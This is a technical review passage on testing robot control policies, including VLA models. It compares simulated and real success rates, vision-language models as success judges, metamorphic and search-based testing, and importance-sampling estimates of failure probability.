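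| Task | Policies | Correlation | Average real success | Average simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishware | 3 | 0.883 | 80% | 33% |
| Store marker in drawer | 3 | 0.915 | 47% | 8% |
| Throw away trash | 3 | 0.910 | 23% | 1% |
| Serve fruits | 5 | 0.960 | 25% | 30% |
| Cup in bowl | 5 | 0.907 | 90% | 74% |
| Marker in cup | 5 | 0.995 | 67% | 65% |
| Clear table | 5 | 0.810 | 13% | 21% |

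A correlation between simulated and real results measures whether policies that do better in simulation also do better in reality. It stays high even if the simulator makes every policy look much worse. In the dishware task, π0 succeeded in every real trial but in only 34% of simulated ones. A search in that simulation would find many failures, most of which would probably not occur in reality.

The correlations are also computed from only three policies. With so few, two unrelated sets of success rates would reach a correlation of 0.9 or more about one time in seven. Agreement across all seven tasks is much stronger evidence than any single correlation, but it only supports using simulation to compare policies. Ranawaka and colleagues did not test whether the scenes where a policy fails in simulation are the ones where it fails on the robot.

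### Average scenes and extreme scenes

A simulator can predict a policy's average success rate closely even when half of the failures it produces are false. For example, a policy might fail in 50 of 10,000 real mug scenes. The simulator reproduces those 50 failures and adds 50 more, in which the mug's handle sinks into the table. Real success is 99.5% and simulated success is 99.0%, but half of the simulated failures are artifacts. If the artifacts also have the lowest robustness scores, a search will find them first. Real trials can correct the simulator's average, but the corrected average doesn't identify the false failures.

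A few studies have used real robots to test failures found by search. The 3D-printed plugs of Goel and colleagues failed about as often on the real arm as in simulation. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) optimized the surface patterns of cubes and cylinders in simulation to mislead a robot. In 30 trials per object, the real objects also misled the robot, though slightly less effectively.

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) give the clearest measurement of how often failures found in simulation also happen on a real robot. They searched for small patches of noise in a rover's camera image that would make its neural network steer wrongly, ran them in a simulator, and then tested a sample on the physical rover. Of the patches that made the simulated rover fail, 95% also made the real one fail. But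 only 67% of the patches that made the real rover fail did so in simulation. This is good evidence that failures found by search can be real. Failures caused by image noise probably transfer more easily than those caused by a slippery mug, though, because they don't depend on simulated friction or contact.

Simulators can also hide failures. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa et al., 2026) compared two policies on three tasks in three scenes, and its simulation identified the better policy in eight of nine comparisons. To avoid unrealistic slipping, the simulator attaches an object to the gripper as soon as both fingers touch it, so no search in this simulator could find a failure in which a mug slips out of the gripper.

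To estimate what fraction of the failures found by search are real, the tester can pick some at random and recreate them on hardware. If 20 out of 20 recur, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 86% of the failures are real. Picking the most convincing failures instead could inflate the estimate, since they may be the most likely to recur. Each scene may also need several runs.

### Vision-language models as judges

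Many laboratories now use vision-language models as success checkers. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. Each model judged from the instruction and the recording whether the robot had succeeded. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures judged correctly. Guessing gives a score of 0.50.

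The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77, though stronger general models have appeared since its release in 2025. The five models built specially for detecting robot failures scored between 0.50 and 0.63, below every general-purpose model except the smallest. The models did well when success depended on which object moved, but badly when it depended on physical contact. In assembly tasks, where a part may stop just short of its slot, none scored above 0.60. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to answer that the robot had succeeded. Cropping the image to the region that decides the outcome raised the best model's score by 2.3 points, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong.

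A score of 0.77 is worse than it sounds when failures are rare. Suppose that a policy fails in 20 of 1,000 rollouts. Here are two judges with a balanced accuracy of 0.77:

| Judge | Real failures reported | Successes reported as failures | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 77% of failures and 77% of successes | 15 of 20 | 225 of 980 | 6% |
| Right on 59% of failures and 95% of successes | 12 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 19% |

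The second judge is biased towards reporting success, as the models in FailBench were. Its reports of failure are more reliable, but it misses eight of the 20 failures.

A search can make a checker's errors more common. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 checking methods for robots, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) explain that optimizing against a checker leads towards inputs it misjudges. All the agreement rates in their survey come from rollouts that were not selected this way. They also describe a checker whose accuracy differed by eight points between real recordings and videos from a world model, which its developers attribute to artifacts in the generated videos.

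Automatic judges can look much more accurate in simulation. *SceneSmith* (2026) reports that its evaluator agreed with people on 99.7% of 300 judgments. But 100 of those judgments were of scenes before the robot had moved, and the other 200 were of two policies that succeeded 16 and 12 times in 100 attempts each. If none of the starting scenes already met the goal, a judge that always answered "not done" would have been right 91% of the time.

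The simplest safeguard is for a person to watch every failure the search selects. Watching one recording from each of the 67 scenes above would take about an hour if each recording lasts a minute.

### Comparing two runs

Metamorphic testing avoids the need for a verdict on any single run. The tester runs the policy twice, with a change whose effect on the movement is predictable, and checks whether the two paths are related as expected. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, define five such relations:

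- Replacing the verb with a synonym should leave the path about the same.
- Adding an object away from the target should leave it about the same.
- Changing the brightness slightly should leave it about the same.
- Negating the instruction ("Don't pick the apple") should change the path.
- Moving the target should change the path by a similar distance.

They measure the difference between two paths with the Fréchet distance. If two people each walk one of the paths without turning back, joined by a rope, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest rope that lets both reach the end.

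The experiment covered five VLA models, two simulated robots and four tasks. It started from 1,864 runs that an ordinary success checker had passed, and applied all five changes to each one, for 9,320 comparisons. The checker also judged every changed run. The results depended on how far apart two paths could be before they counted as different:

| Threshold | Broken relation only | Checker reports failure only | Both |
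|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 3,527 | 640 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 m | 1,991 | 1,776 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 m | 882 | 2,877 | 1,418 |

Two experts examined a sample of 192 failures. The checker caught mostly unfinished tasks, while broken relations also revealed collisions, unstable movements and needless detours. For example, a broken relation might expose a glass knocked over on the way to the mug, which a rule about lifting height would miss.

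The number of broken relations is not a failure rate. Valle and colleagues set the thresholds at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis, so roughly 80%, 50% and 20% of comparisons should exceed them and count as broken. The actual shares were 77%, 48% and 25%. They describe a broken relation as a potential fault, since a robot can safely reach the same mug by two different routes.

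Chance affects this method too. The starting runs had all succeeded once, so some were lucky, and a policy's path can vary even if nothing changes. Rerunning each starting scene unchanged would show how much the path normally varies. A tester could then count a relation as broken only if the change moves the path further than that.

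## Does search find more than even sampling with the same number of tests?

For current VLA models, search usually finds more failures per test. The main evidence is FATE-VLA, in which Kanwal and colleagues gave several methods of choosing tests 200 simulated runs each. Methods that learned from earlier outcomes found far more failures than random testing on three of the four models. But those models also failed often under random testing, and the extra failures may be repeats of the same fault or faults that users rarely meet.

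### Adaptive random testing with a learner

FATE-VLA builds on adaptive random testing, a software-testing method that spreads tests out. Before each test, the algorithm generates a set of random scenes and measures how far each one is from the nearest scene already tested. It then runs the scene with the largest distance, regardless of whether earlier tests passed or failed.

Kanwal and colleagues add a classifier that predicts from the object, its position and its orientation whether a scene will fail. The classifier is either a decision tree, which sorts scenes with a series of yes-or-no questions, or a random forest. It starts working once the tests include at least one success and one failure, and the algorithm retrains it after every test. There are two ways of combining its predictions with distance:

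- **Sorting** ranks the random scenes from the most distant to the least and runs the first one that the classifier expects to fail. If it expects none to fail, the algorithm runs the most distant scene.
- **Weighting** generates some scenes near earlier failures and others across the whole space. It runs the scene with the highest value of α · p + (1 − α) · d, where p is the predicted chance of failure, d is the distance on a scale from 0 to 1, and α grows with each test up to 0.85.

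Suppose scene A is close to earlier failures, with p = 0.8 and d = 0.1, and scene B is far from every earlier test, with p = 0.3 and d = 0.9. At test 50 of 200, α is 0.25, so A scores 0.28 and B scores 0.75, and the weighting method runs B. At test 170, α is 0.85, so A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.39, and the method runs A. The sorting method would run A both times, because A is the only scene that the classifier predicts will fail.

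### Two hundred tests of four models

The robot had to pick up one of seven objects in a simulator. Kanwal and colleagues chose this task because earlier studies found that VLA models did best on it, which should make failures harder to find. They repeated each 200-test campaign ten times. The table gives the median share of tests that failed:

| Model | Random | Spread out, no learning | Weakest of four learning variants | Best of four learning variants |
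|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 62.8% | 65.3% |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 52.7% | 60.0% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 65.1% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

For GR00T N1.6, the best search variant found about 131 failures in 200 tests, compared with 71 for random testing. Picking the best of four variants after the fact slightly overstates the search's advantage, but even the weakest variant beat random testing by 11 to 27 points on the first three models. The learning methods pulled ahead within the first 50 tests. Because the search chose which tests to run, its higher figures don't measure how often the policy fails in general.

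Spreading tests out without learning added only about one point, as expected, because evenly spread tests and random tests both fail, on average, as often as the policy fails over the whole space. Spreading tests out can only help find a small failure region sooner. If a region fills 1% of the space, random tests take 100 attempts on average to hit it. Even with no overlap between tests, a tester who doesn't know where the region is would still need about 50.

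Software testers have argued about adaptive random testing for years. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) cites a 2006 paper called "Is adaptive random testing really better than random testing", and *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) cites a 2011 paper called "Adaptive random testing: An illusion of effectiveness?"

### How much work the search saves

*VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a random scene generator that later studies have used as a starting point or a baseline. The generator randomly chooses the target object, its position, other objects on the table, the brightness of the lighting and small shifts of the camera. It rejects impossible combinations, such as putting an apple inside a drinks can, and does not use test outcomes to choose later scenes. The study generated 18,604 scenes to test seven VLA models released between 2022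 and 2024. In 1,000 random scenes per task, the models picked up the right object 12.4% of the time on average and put one object inside another 0.5% of the time.

Random testing found failures in these models easily. At about 20 seconds per simulated run, random testing of GR00T N1.6 would need about 168 more tests, or 55 minutes, to match the 131 failures found by the best search. On a physical robot, at the pace Gläßer and colleagues reported for Spot, those 168 tests would take more than three days. The saving therefore matters much more on hardware, where nobody has yet run this comparison for a VLA model.

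*VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides a second comparison with an equal number of tests. Its method ranks a pool of VLATest scenes before running any. A scene ranks high if the most similar training examples call for a different movement from the one the model predicts. The method then removes scenes that resemble each other, to avoid testing the same fault repeatedly. On two older models, RT-1-X and OpenVLA, 723 of its 800 tests failed (90.4%), compared with 669 of 800 for VLATest (83.6%). Unlike a black-box search, this method needs the model's training data and internal activations.

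How much search can gain depends on how often random tests fail. When 83.6% of them fail, no method can find more than 1.2 times as many failures, and for GR00T N1.6 the limit is 2.8 times. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), which studies models that describe what is happening inside a car, reports failure rates up to five times those of random testing. That is possible only if random tests fail 20% of the time or less.

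### Testing near the boundary

*ROBOGATE* aims its extra tests at the boundary between success and failure, where the outcome is hardest to predict. The tested system is a scripted pick-and-place program, not a learned policy. The study split its first 20,000 tests equally between a Franka arm and a UR5e arm with a suction gripper, and ran the 10,000 boundary tests only on the Franka.

The program failed in 66.7% of the even tests on the Franka and in 36.2% of the boundary tests. The boundary tests were meant to improve a model that predicts failure from conditions such as the object's weight and friction, so their lower failure rate does not make them worse. The model's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen success, rose from 0.754 with the even tests to 0.780 with both batches. Guessing gives 0.5.

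This gain is modest and may not come from the choice of tests, since the second model learned from 20,000 Franka tests and the first from 10,000. *ROBOGATE* also compares methods at 20,000 tests each, but its figure for even testing is the same 0.754 it gave earlier for 10,000 tests, and its figure for testing only near the boundary, 0.760, is an estimate. The steering was also imprecise. Only 31.1% of the second batch landed in the boundary zone, below the paper's estimate of about 40% for even sampling within the narrowed ranges.

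The most practical result is a formula for the friction at which the program succeeds half the time:

friction = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

where m is the object's mass in kilograms. It gives 0.43 for a 100-gram object and 0.82 for a 1-kilogram one. The accompanying text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which doesn't match the formula.

The figures for a fixed list of 68 scenes also conflict. The abstract gives the VLA model Octo-Small a success rate of 30.9%, but the results section gives all seven VLA models 0%. The abstract's figure is probably left over from an earlier version. One of the seven was a GR00T N1.6 model that had succeeded 97.65% of the time in the simulator where its training data came from. As with Q-DEG's uniform baseline, scenes in which a model always fails cannot show which search method is better.

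### Are the extra failures different?

Wang and colleagues measure variety with trajectory coverage, the share of positions on the desk where a test has placed the target object. Their coverage was 9% to 10% after ten tests, 62% to 66% after 100, and 100% after 1,000. Placing the object at random in one of 100 equal cells for each test would give almost the same figures (9.6%, 63.4% and 100%), so the measure mostly reflects the number of tests. A set of tests could also reach 100% without changing the object or the lighting.

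Kanwal and colleagues use this measure and add two more. One counts only the positions covered by failed runs, and the other gives the share of the seven objects that failed at least once. For GR00T N1.6 the results were:

| Method | Failures in 200 tests | Desk positions covered by failures | Objects with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71 | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Spread out, no learning | 73 | 79.9% | 95.8% |
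| Sorting, random forest | 131 | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| Weighting, random forest | 126 | 82.5% | 97.1% |

The sorting method found 84% more failures than random testing, but the area they covered grew by less than five percentage points. Most of the extra failures were probably in places where random testing had already found some. Sorting also missed about one object in seven, which random testing rarely did. Weighting found nearly as many failures without missing any objects, so it is the better choice for a developer who wants varied failures.

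Neither measure counts causes. If a policy cannot grip the sponge anywhere on the desk, its failures will cover many positions, although one repair might remove them all. Similarly, if the arm always misses in the far-left corner, that single fault could produce a failure with each of the seven objects. It is more direct to record what went wrong. Among the Franka's failures in the even and boundary tests together, *ROBOGATE* reports 38.1% timeouts, 26.6% lost grips, 20.4% collisions and 14.9% missed grasps.

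### Rare failures

We can learn little from the FATE-VLA results about policies that rarely fail, because the classifier cannot start until the tests include a failure. If a policy failed in 0.1% of scenes, about 82% of random campaigns of 200 tests would find no failures. The figure would be similar for spread-out tests, so the classifier would never start in most campaigns.

The evidence that search helps with rare failures comes from other kinds of systems, such as the simulated car of Elimelech and colleagues and the aircraft of Lee and colleagues. Both searches could use a distance as a guide before they found a first failure. A VLA test that records only success or failure provides no such guide.

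### More faults found, less reliable robot

Software engineers faced a similar choice long before VLA models. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares debug testing, which looks for inputs that seem likely to cause failures, with operational testing, which draws inputs as they occur in real use. It judges each method by how often the program fails after developers have repaired every fault the tests found.

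A fault here means a group of failing inputs that one repair removes. Each fault i has a failure rate qᵢ, the chance that one real use triggers it, and a detection rate dᵢ, the chance that one test does. A fault remains only if all n tests miss it, so the average failure probability left after the repairs is

Σ qᵢ · (1 − dᵢ)ⁿ

In operational testing, dᵢ equals qᵢ.

Suppose the mug policy has 11 faults. One appears when the mug stands beside the sink, and it causes a failure in 2% of real attempts. The other ten involve unusual lamps and camera angles, and each causes a failure in 0.05% of attempts. The policy therefore fails 2.5% of the time. A search triggers each of the ten rare faults in 5% of its tests, but the spot beside the sink is a small part of its scenario space, so it triggers that fault in only 0.5%. After 100 tests and the repairs, the averages are:

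| Tests | Faults found, out of 11 | Failure probability after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from real use | 1.4 | 0.74% |
| Search that mostly triggers rare faults | 10.3 | 1.21% |
| Search that triggers every fault in 5% of tests | 10.9 | 0.015% |

The first search finds seven times as many faults as operational testing but leaves a less reliable robot, because it often misses the one fault that matters most. Frankl and colleagues call such a situation the "debugger's nightmare". The second search, however, does far better than either. Debug testing is always better on average if it is more likely than real use to trigger every fault.

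The best method also depends on the number of tests. In the mug example, the first search overtakes operational testing after about 300 tests, by which point it has probably found the fault beside the sink. Operational testing would need thousands of tests to find most of the rare faults. The reverse happens in one example from Frankl and colleagues, where debug testing leads at first and operational testing overtakes it after about 1,300 tests.

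Averages can also hide the risk of missing a reliability target. Frankl and colleagues describe a program with one fault that causes a failure in 1% of uses and five that each cause a failure in 0.1% of uses. With six tests, a debug tester with good intuition about the small faults has a 97% chance of finding at least one fault, compared with 9% for operational testing. But the debug tester has a 4.1% chance of getting the program's failure probability down to 1%, compared with 5.8% for operational testing. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Strigini and Pizza, 1998) continues this work by examining the effect of differences in quality between programs.

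Some of the model's assumptions fit robots badly. It assumes that the same input always gives the same result, that testers notice every failure, and that a repair removes a fault without creating new ones. Retraining a VLA model can create new faults. For example, training on Q-DEG's scenes made π0.5 worse at the default tasks. The analysis also weighs faults only by how often they occur, but a rare fault that makes the arm hit someone's hand may deserve repair before a common one that leaves the mug on the table. Frankl and colleagues suggest that testers could apply the same analysis separately to failures of each severity.

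In FATE-VLA, neither the search nor the random baseline tests the mix of scenes a user would meet. Random testing gives the seven objects equal shares of the tests, while a real kitchen might contain many spoons and no eggplants. To find out which method leads to a more reliable robot, a developer could repair one copy of the policy with the failures from search and another with the failures from random testing, then test both on scenes drawn from real use. Zhao and colleagues came closest to this with their retrained models, but they did not draw their test scenes from real use.

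## Can searched tests be turned into an estimate of how often the robot fails?

A tester can estimate the failure probability P from searched tests by weighting each one. The weight depends on how often the scenario occurs in real use and how likely the search was to test it. Without weights, the share of searched tests that fail does not estimate P, because it depends on how many tests the search ran in scenes where the robot tends to fail.

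### A 60% failure rate that means 0.75%

Suppose a search has shown that the mug policy performs poorly when the handle points away from the arm and the lamp is low. According to records, 1% of real attempts happen in such scenes. The tester defines this group of scenes before running 200 new tests, 160 inside the group and 40 outside it. Both inside and outside the group, the tester picks scenes at random, in proportion to how often they occur in real use.

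| | Share of real use | Tests | Failures | Contribution to P | Highest contribution (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | 1% | 160 | 120 (75%) | 0.01 × 75% = 0.75% | 0.8% |
| Outside the region | 99% | 40 | 0 | 0% | 7.1% |

The raw failure rate is 120 out of 200, or 60%, while the weighted estimate is 0.75%. If the tester had run 40 tests inside and 160 outside, the raw rate would have been about 15%, but the weighted estimate would still have been about 0.75%.

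The last column shows that most of the uncertainty comes from outside the region, which makes up 99% of real use. Forty tests there without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to 7.2%. The 160 tests inside the region give a more precise estimate of a failure rate that can hardly affect the total. If 160 tests had been run outside the region instead, again without a failure, the limit there would fall to 1.9%.

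The calculation is valid only because the tester chose the region before running these tests. Drawing the region around the failures afterwards would bring back the selection effect, which makes scenes where the robot failed by chance look worse than they are.

### Weighting each test

Importance sampling extends this calculation to searches that give every scenario its own chance of a test. Write w(x) for the share of real use that scenario x makes up, as before, and q(x) for the probability that the search picks x. The failure probability doesn't change if each term is multiplied and divided by q(x):

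P = Σ w(x) · f(x) = Σ q(x) · [w(x) / q(x)] · f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn with probabilities q(x). The tester can therefore estimate it from n searched tests:

P ≈ (1/n) · Σ [w(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if test i failed and 0 if it succeeded. The ratio w(x)/q(x) is the weight of the test. In the mug example, a test inside the region has a weight of 0.01/0.8, or 0.0125, and a test outside has a weight of 0.99/0.2, or 4.95. The 120 failures give 120 × 0.0125 / 200, which is 0.75% again. A single failure outside the region would have added 4.95/200, or 2.5 percentage points, and more than quadrupled the estimate.

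If each scenario always has the same outcome, the best sampling distribution q picks only scenarios that fail, in proportion to how often they occur in real use. Every test then has a weight of exactly P, the failure rate, so a single test is enough to find it. Nobody can build this q without already knowing P, but many methods are designed to approximate it.

Most of the searches in the earlier sections don't provide q(x). Q-DEG, for example, repairs each scene after drawing it, so the probability of the final scene is unknown. A tester can still use such a search to choose regions and then run fresh tests inside and outside them.

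### A precise estimate that misses most failures

The formula is correct on average only if q(x) is above zero wherever a failure can happen in real use. Even then, the estimate from a limited number of tests can be far too low. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a system with two failure regions and a sampler aimed at only one of them.

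Their set-up applies to a mug on a table that somebody pushes. Suppose the push is measured in standard deviations from zero, and the policy drops the mug if the push exceeds 4 to the right or 3 to the left. The true failure probability is 0.138%, almost all of it from pushes to the left. A search finds the failure on the right, and the tester draws 10,000 tests from a bell curve centred there.

A test drawn from this curve has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of being a push of more than 3 to the left. The tester will therefore almost certainly see only failures on the right and estimate P at 0.0032%, with a standard error of about 2% of that value. This estimate is 44 times too low, although its small standard error makes it look precise.

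A search that misses one way of failing can give estimates that are consistent but far too low. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports an experiment in which a controller had to keep a pendulum from falling to the left or right. The true failure probability was about 20 in a million. The cross-entropy method, a standard technique, learned to cause falls in only one direction. Over ten trials of 50,000 runs each, its estimates were 54% too low on average and varied by only about 5 percentage points. Estimates from random sampling varied by 99 points, so a tester who judged the methods by their spread would have wrongly trusted the cross-entropy method.

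### Keeping a share of random tests

The standard remedy is to draw a fixed share of the tests, α, from the operational distribution and let the search choose the rest. If s(x) is the search's own distribution, then

q(x) = α · w(x) + (1 − α) · s(x), so w(x) / q(x) ≤ 1/α

If 10% of the tests are drawn from the distribution of conditions the robot will face in use, no test's importance weight can exceed ten. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, showed that this makes importance sampling more reliable.

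In the example of the pushed table, about 1,000 of the 10,000 tests would now come from real use, and there is a 74% chance that at least one of them is a failure to the left. Each such failure has a weight of almost ten and adds 0.1 percentage points, so a single one raises the estimate from 0.003% to about 0.1%. In the other 26% of cases, the estimate stays far too low, and the tester should instead report the 0.3% upper bound that follows from 1,000 real-use tests without a failure.

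A larger share α of random tests gives more protection but leaves fewer tests for the search. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) recommends including the operational distribution, but notes that the estimate can still be much less precise than one from the best search distribution alone. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) points out that the method becomes plain random testing as α approaches 1. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) analyses samplers that learn from data. In its error bound, one term grows with the sampler's error and shrinks as α rises, while another grows with α, so a more accurate sampler needs a smaller α.

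### Bayesian safety validation

Moss and colleagues combine a search with an estimate of P. Each round of their Bayesian safety validation refits a model that predicts the chance of failure, then adds three tests:

1. **Exploration** picks the scenario where the model is most uncertain, favouring scenarios that are common in real use. This preference fades as the rounds go on, so the search eventually covers rare scenarios too.
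2. **Boundary refinement** picks a scenario where the predicted chance of failure is close to 50%, with the same fading preference.
3. **Failure sampling** draws a random scenario from the area where the model predicts failure, in proportion to real use.

After the last round, the method lays a 500 by 500 grid over the two test parameters, and a surrogate model predicts whether the robot fails at each point. To estimate the failure rate, the method adds up the shares of real use at the points where the model predicts failure and divides by the total over all points. Calculating this directly, without the surrogate model, would take 250,000 runs.

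The authors tested the importance of each rule on a problem with two separate failure regions and a known failure probability, using 90 tests:

| Rules used | Tests that failed | Error in the estimate of P |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41.1% | 93.7% |
| Failure sampling only | 70.7% | 21.7% |
| All three | 29.8% | 3.6% |

The rule that found the most failures gave an estimate six times less accurate than the one from all three rules together. Boundary refinement did worst because it tends to stay at the edge of one region.

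With 999 tests on each of three such problems, the full method's error was below 1%. Fitting the same model to evenly spread tests gave errors of 17% to 58% on two of the problems, but as little as 0.3% on the third.

On the runway detector, 571 of 999 searched tests failed (57.2%), and the estimated failure probability was 0.58%. At that rate, 999 random tests from the operational distribution would produce about six failures. The estimate settled after just over 400 tests, but its accuracy is unconfirmed because nobody knows the detector's true failure probability.

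The grid calculation assumes that a scenario either always fails or never does. It would give a failure probability of zero to a policy that dropped the mug 30% of the time in every scenario, because no point would reach 50%. For systems whose results can vary between runs of the same scenario, Moss and colleagues instead draw the tests at random and weight the observed results. They tested this on a simulated decision-making agent that fails in 0.041% of ordinary runs. About 9% of the searched runs failed, and the resulting estimate varied less than an estimate from random runs.

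A grid also becomes impossible with many parameters, and a failure region that the surrogate model has not discovered still counts as zero.

### Rare-event simulation for cars and rockets

To estimate a failure probability of one in 100,000 to within about 10%, random testing needs around ten million runs. Rare-event simulation reduces this number by moving the tests towards failure in stages.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to a simulated self-driving car on a motorway with five other cars. The method draws a batch of scenarios, keeps the most dangerous ones (for example, the worst 1%), and shifts its sampling distribution towards them, using weights to correct for its earlier shifts. After many rounds, it draws a final batch and calculates a weighted estimate of how often the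 car fails.

They report that their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling. The reduction in runs needed is smaller, and for one of the two driving programs it disappears once the runs used for learning are counted. For that program, the comparison uses 100,000 runs for each method but leaves out the 500,000 that their method used to learn its distribution. Random sampling with all 600,000 runs would have been more precise at each of the four danger levels tested. For the other program, which drives from camera images, learning took only 20,000 runs. Even with those counted, their method cut the variance at the rarest danger level by a factor of about 4.6.

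*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) splits the task of estimating a rare failure's probability into easier steps. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 is hard to sample, but four steps with a probability of one in ten each are easy to sample, and their probabilities multiply to one in 10,000. The method moves a group of scenarios through a series of distributions, each closer to failure than the last, and estimates the ratio between each neighbouring pair. A neural network reshapes the distributions so that neighbouring ones overlap more, which makes the ratios more accurate.

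They gave each method the same budget, 50,000 to 100,000 runs for most systems. The squared error of random sampling shrinks in proportion to the number of runs, so the ratio of the two errors shows how many times more runs random sampling would need:

| System | Failures per million runs | Squared error, random | Squared error, bridge sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter test function | 3.6 | 1.18 | 0.005 | 232 |
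| Rocket landing, design 1 | 23 | 1.10 | 0.010 | 108 |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 240 | 0.087 | 0.008 | 11 |
| Car racing, policy 1 | 25 | 1.09 | 0.23 | 4.8 |
| Car racing, policy 2 | 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 7.8 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 16 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 2.6 |

The racing policies are the closest to a VLA model because they are learned, they drive from images, and 24 numbers describe each track. The saving for these policies was five- to eightfold. The two policies had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, yet one failed more than twice as often as the other.

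On the test function, random sampling was more efficient than these methods whenever failures were more common than about one in 1,000. Current VLA models fail far more often than that, and 200 random tests are enough to measure a failure rate like GR00T N1.6's to within about seven percentage points. Random testing is therefore the better choice for a developer who only wants to know the failure rate. These methods will become useful for estimating it once policies rarely fail.

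### Sampling many kinds of failure

A sampler that covers only some failures gives estimates that are too low, so newer methods try to cover all of them. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images from noise, to produce disturbances. The model takes a robustness score as input and learns to produce disturbances that lead to that score. In each round, they give the model lower scores as input, simulate the disturbances it produces and retrain it on the lowest-scoring ones, until enough of them cause failures.

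They compared the generated failures with 1,000 real ones from long random simulations. For a simulated lunar lander, which fails about once in 1.8 million runs, collecting those took two billion runs and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. The three methods in the comparison each had 100,000 runs:

| System | Method | Generated runs that fail | True failures with a similar generated one |
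|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion model | 66.7% | 87.6% |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91.2% | 3.1% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Diffusion model | 68.7% | 98.1% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Cross-entropy method | 42.4% | 34.1% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Adaptive stress testing | 41.0% | 0.2% |

Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail most often, but almost always in the same way, as expected of a method that looks for the single most likely failure. The experiment measured how well the samples match the true failures but did not estimate P, which would also require the probability of each generated sample.

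Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer do estimate P. Their sampler chooses each disturbance based on the current state of the run, so it can push the pendulum further in the direction it is already leaning. A run's weight is the product of the weights at each time step, so it can become extremely small or large. If a sampler makes every disturbance 10% likelier than in real use, the weight after 200 steps is about five in a billion. A good sampler therefore changes the disturbances only where doing so makes failure more likely. On four systems with failure probabilities of 20 to 66 in a million, their estimates were off by 6% or less on average with 50,000 runs per trial, compared with 15% to 39% for random sampling.

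All four systems are simulations with a known disturbance model and a score for how close each run came to failure. Nobody has yet shown a similar reduction in testing for a VLA model, and the estimates are failure rates in the simulator, not on the physical robot.

### Correcting the simulator with a few real runs

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, released in October 2025, introduces SureSim, which combines many simulated runs with a few real ones. The tester draws a set of scenes at random, simulates all of them, and runs a random subset on the real robot too. The estimate is

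average simulated score over all scenes + average of (real score − simulated score) over the scenes run both ways

Suppose the policy scores 55% over 760 simulated scenes, and in the 60 scenes run both in simulation and on the real robot, the real robot scores 8 points higher. The estimate is then 63%. Adding the 8-point difference corrects the simulator's bias, so the confidence interval is valid even if the simulator is poor, though it will be wider.

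The team tested two policies on pick-and-place tasks with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Each experiment used 60 real trials and a 90% confidence level:

| Policy | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Extra simulated scenes | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy trained on one object | 0.72 | Up to 700 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | About 2,100 | Over 20% |
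| π0, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | About 2,100 | None |

For the diffusion policy, the interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. Without the simulator, the tester would have needed about 80 real trials for the same precision.

The method helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores vary equally, the correlation between them must be above 0.5. To raise the correlation, the team used the same random seed in both settings and averaged each simulated result over 20 slightly different starting positions. More simulation can't make up for a weak correlation. The team increased the number of simulated scenes to 50,000 by reusing objects, but the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000 because its width then depended on the 60 real trials.

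SureSim estimates average performance, and an interval 16 percentage points wide can't distinguish a policy that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 5% of the time. It also requires randomly chosen scenes for the real trials, so scenes where a search found failures can't simply be used instead. As future work, SureSim suggests running more of the real trials in scenes where the simulator is least accurate.

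### Estimating the operational distribution

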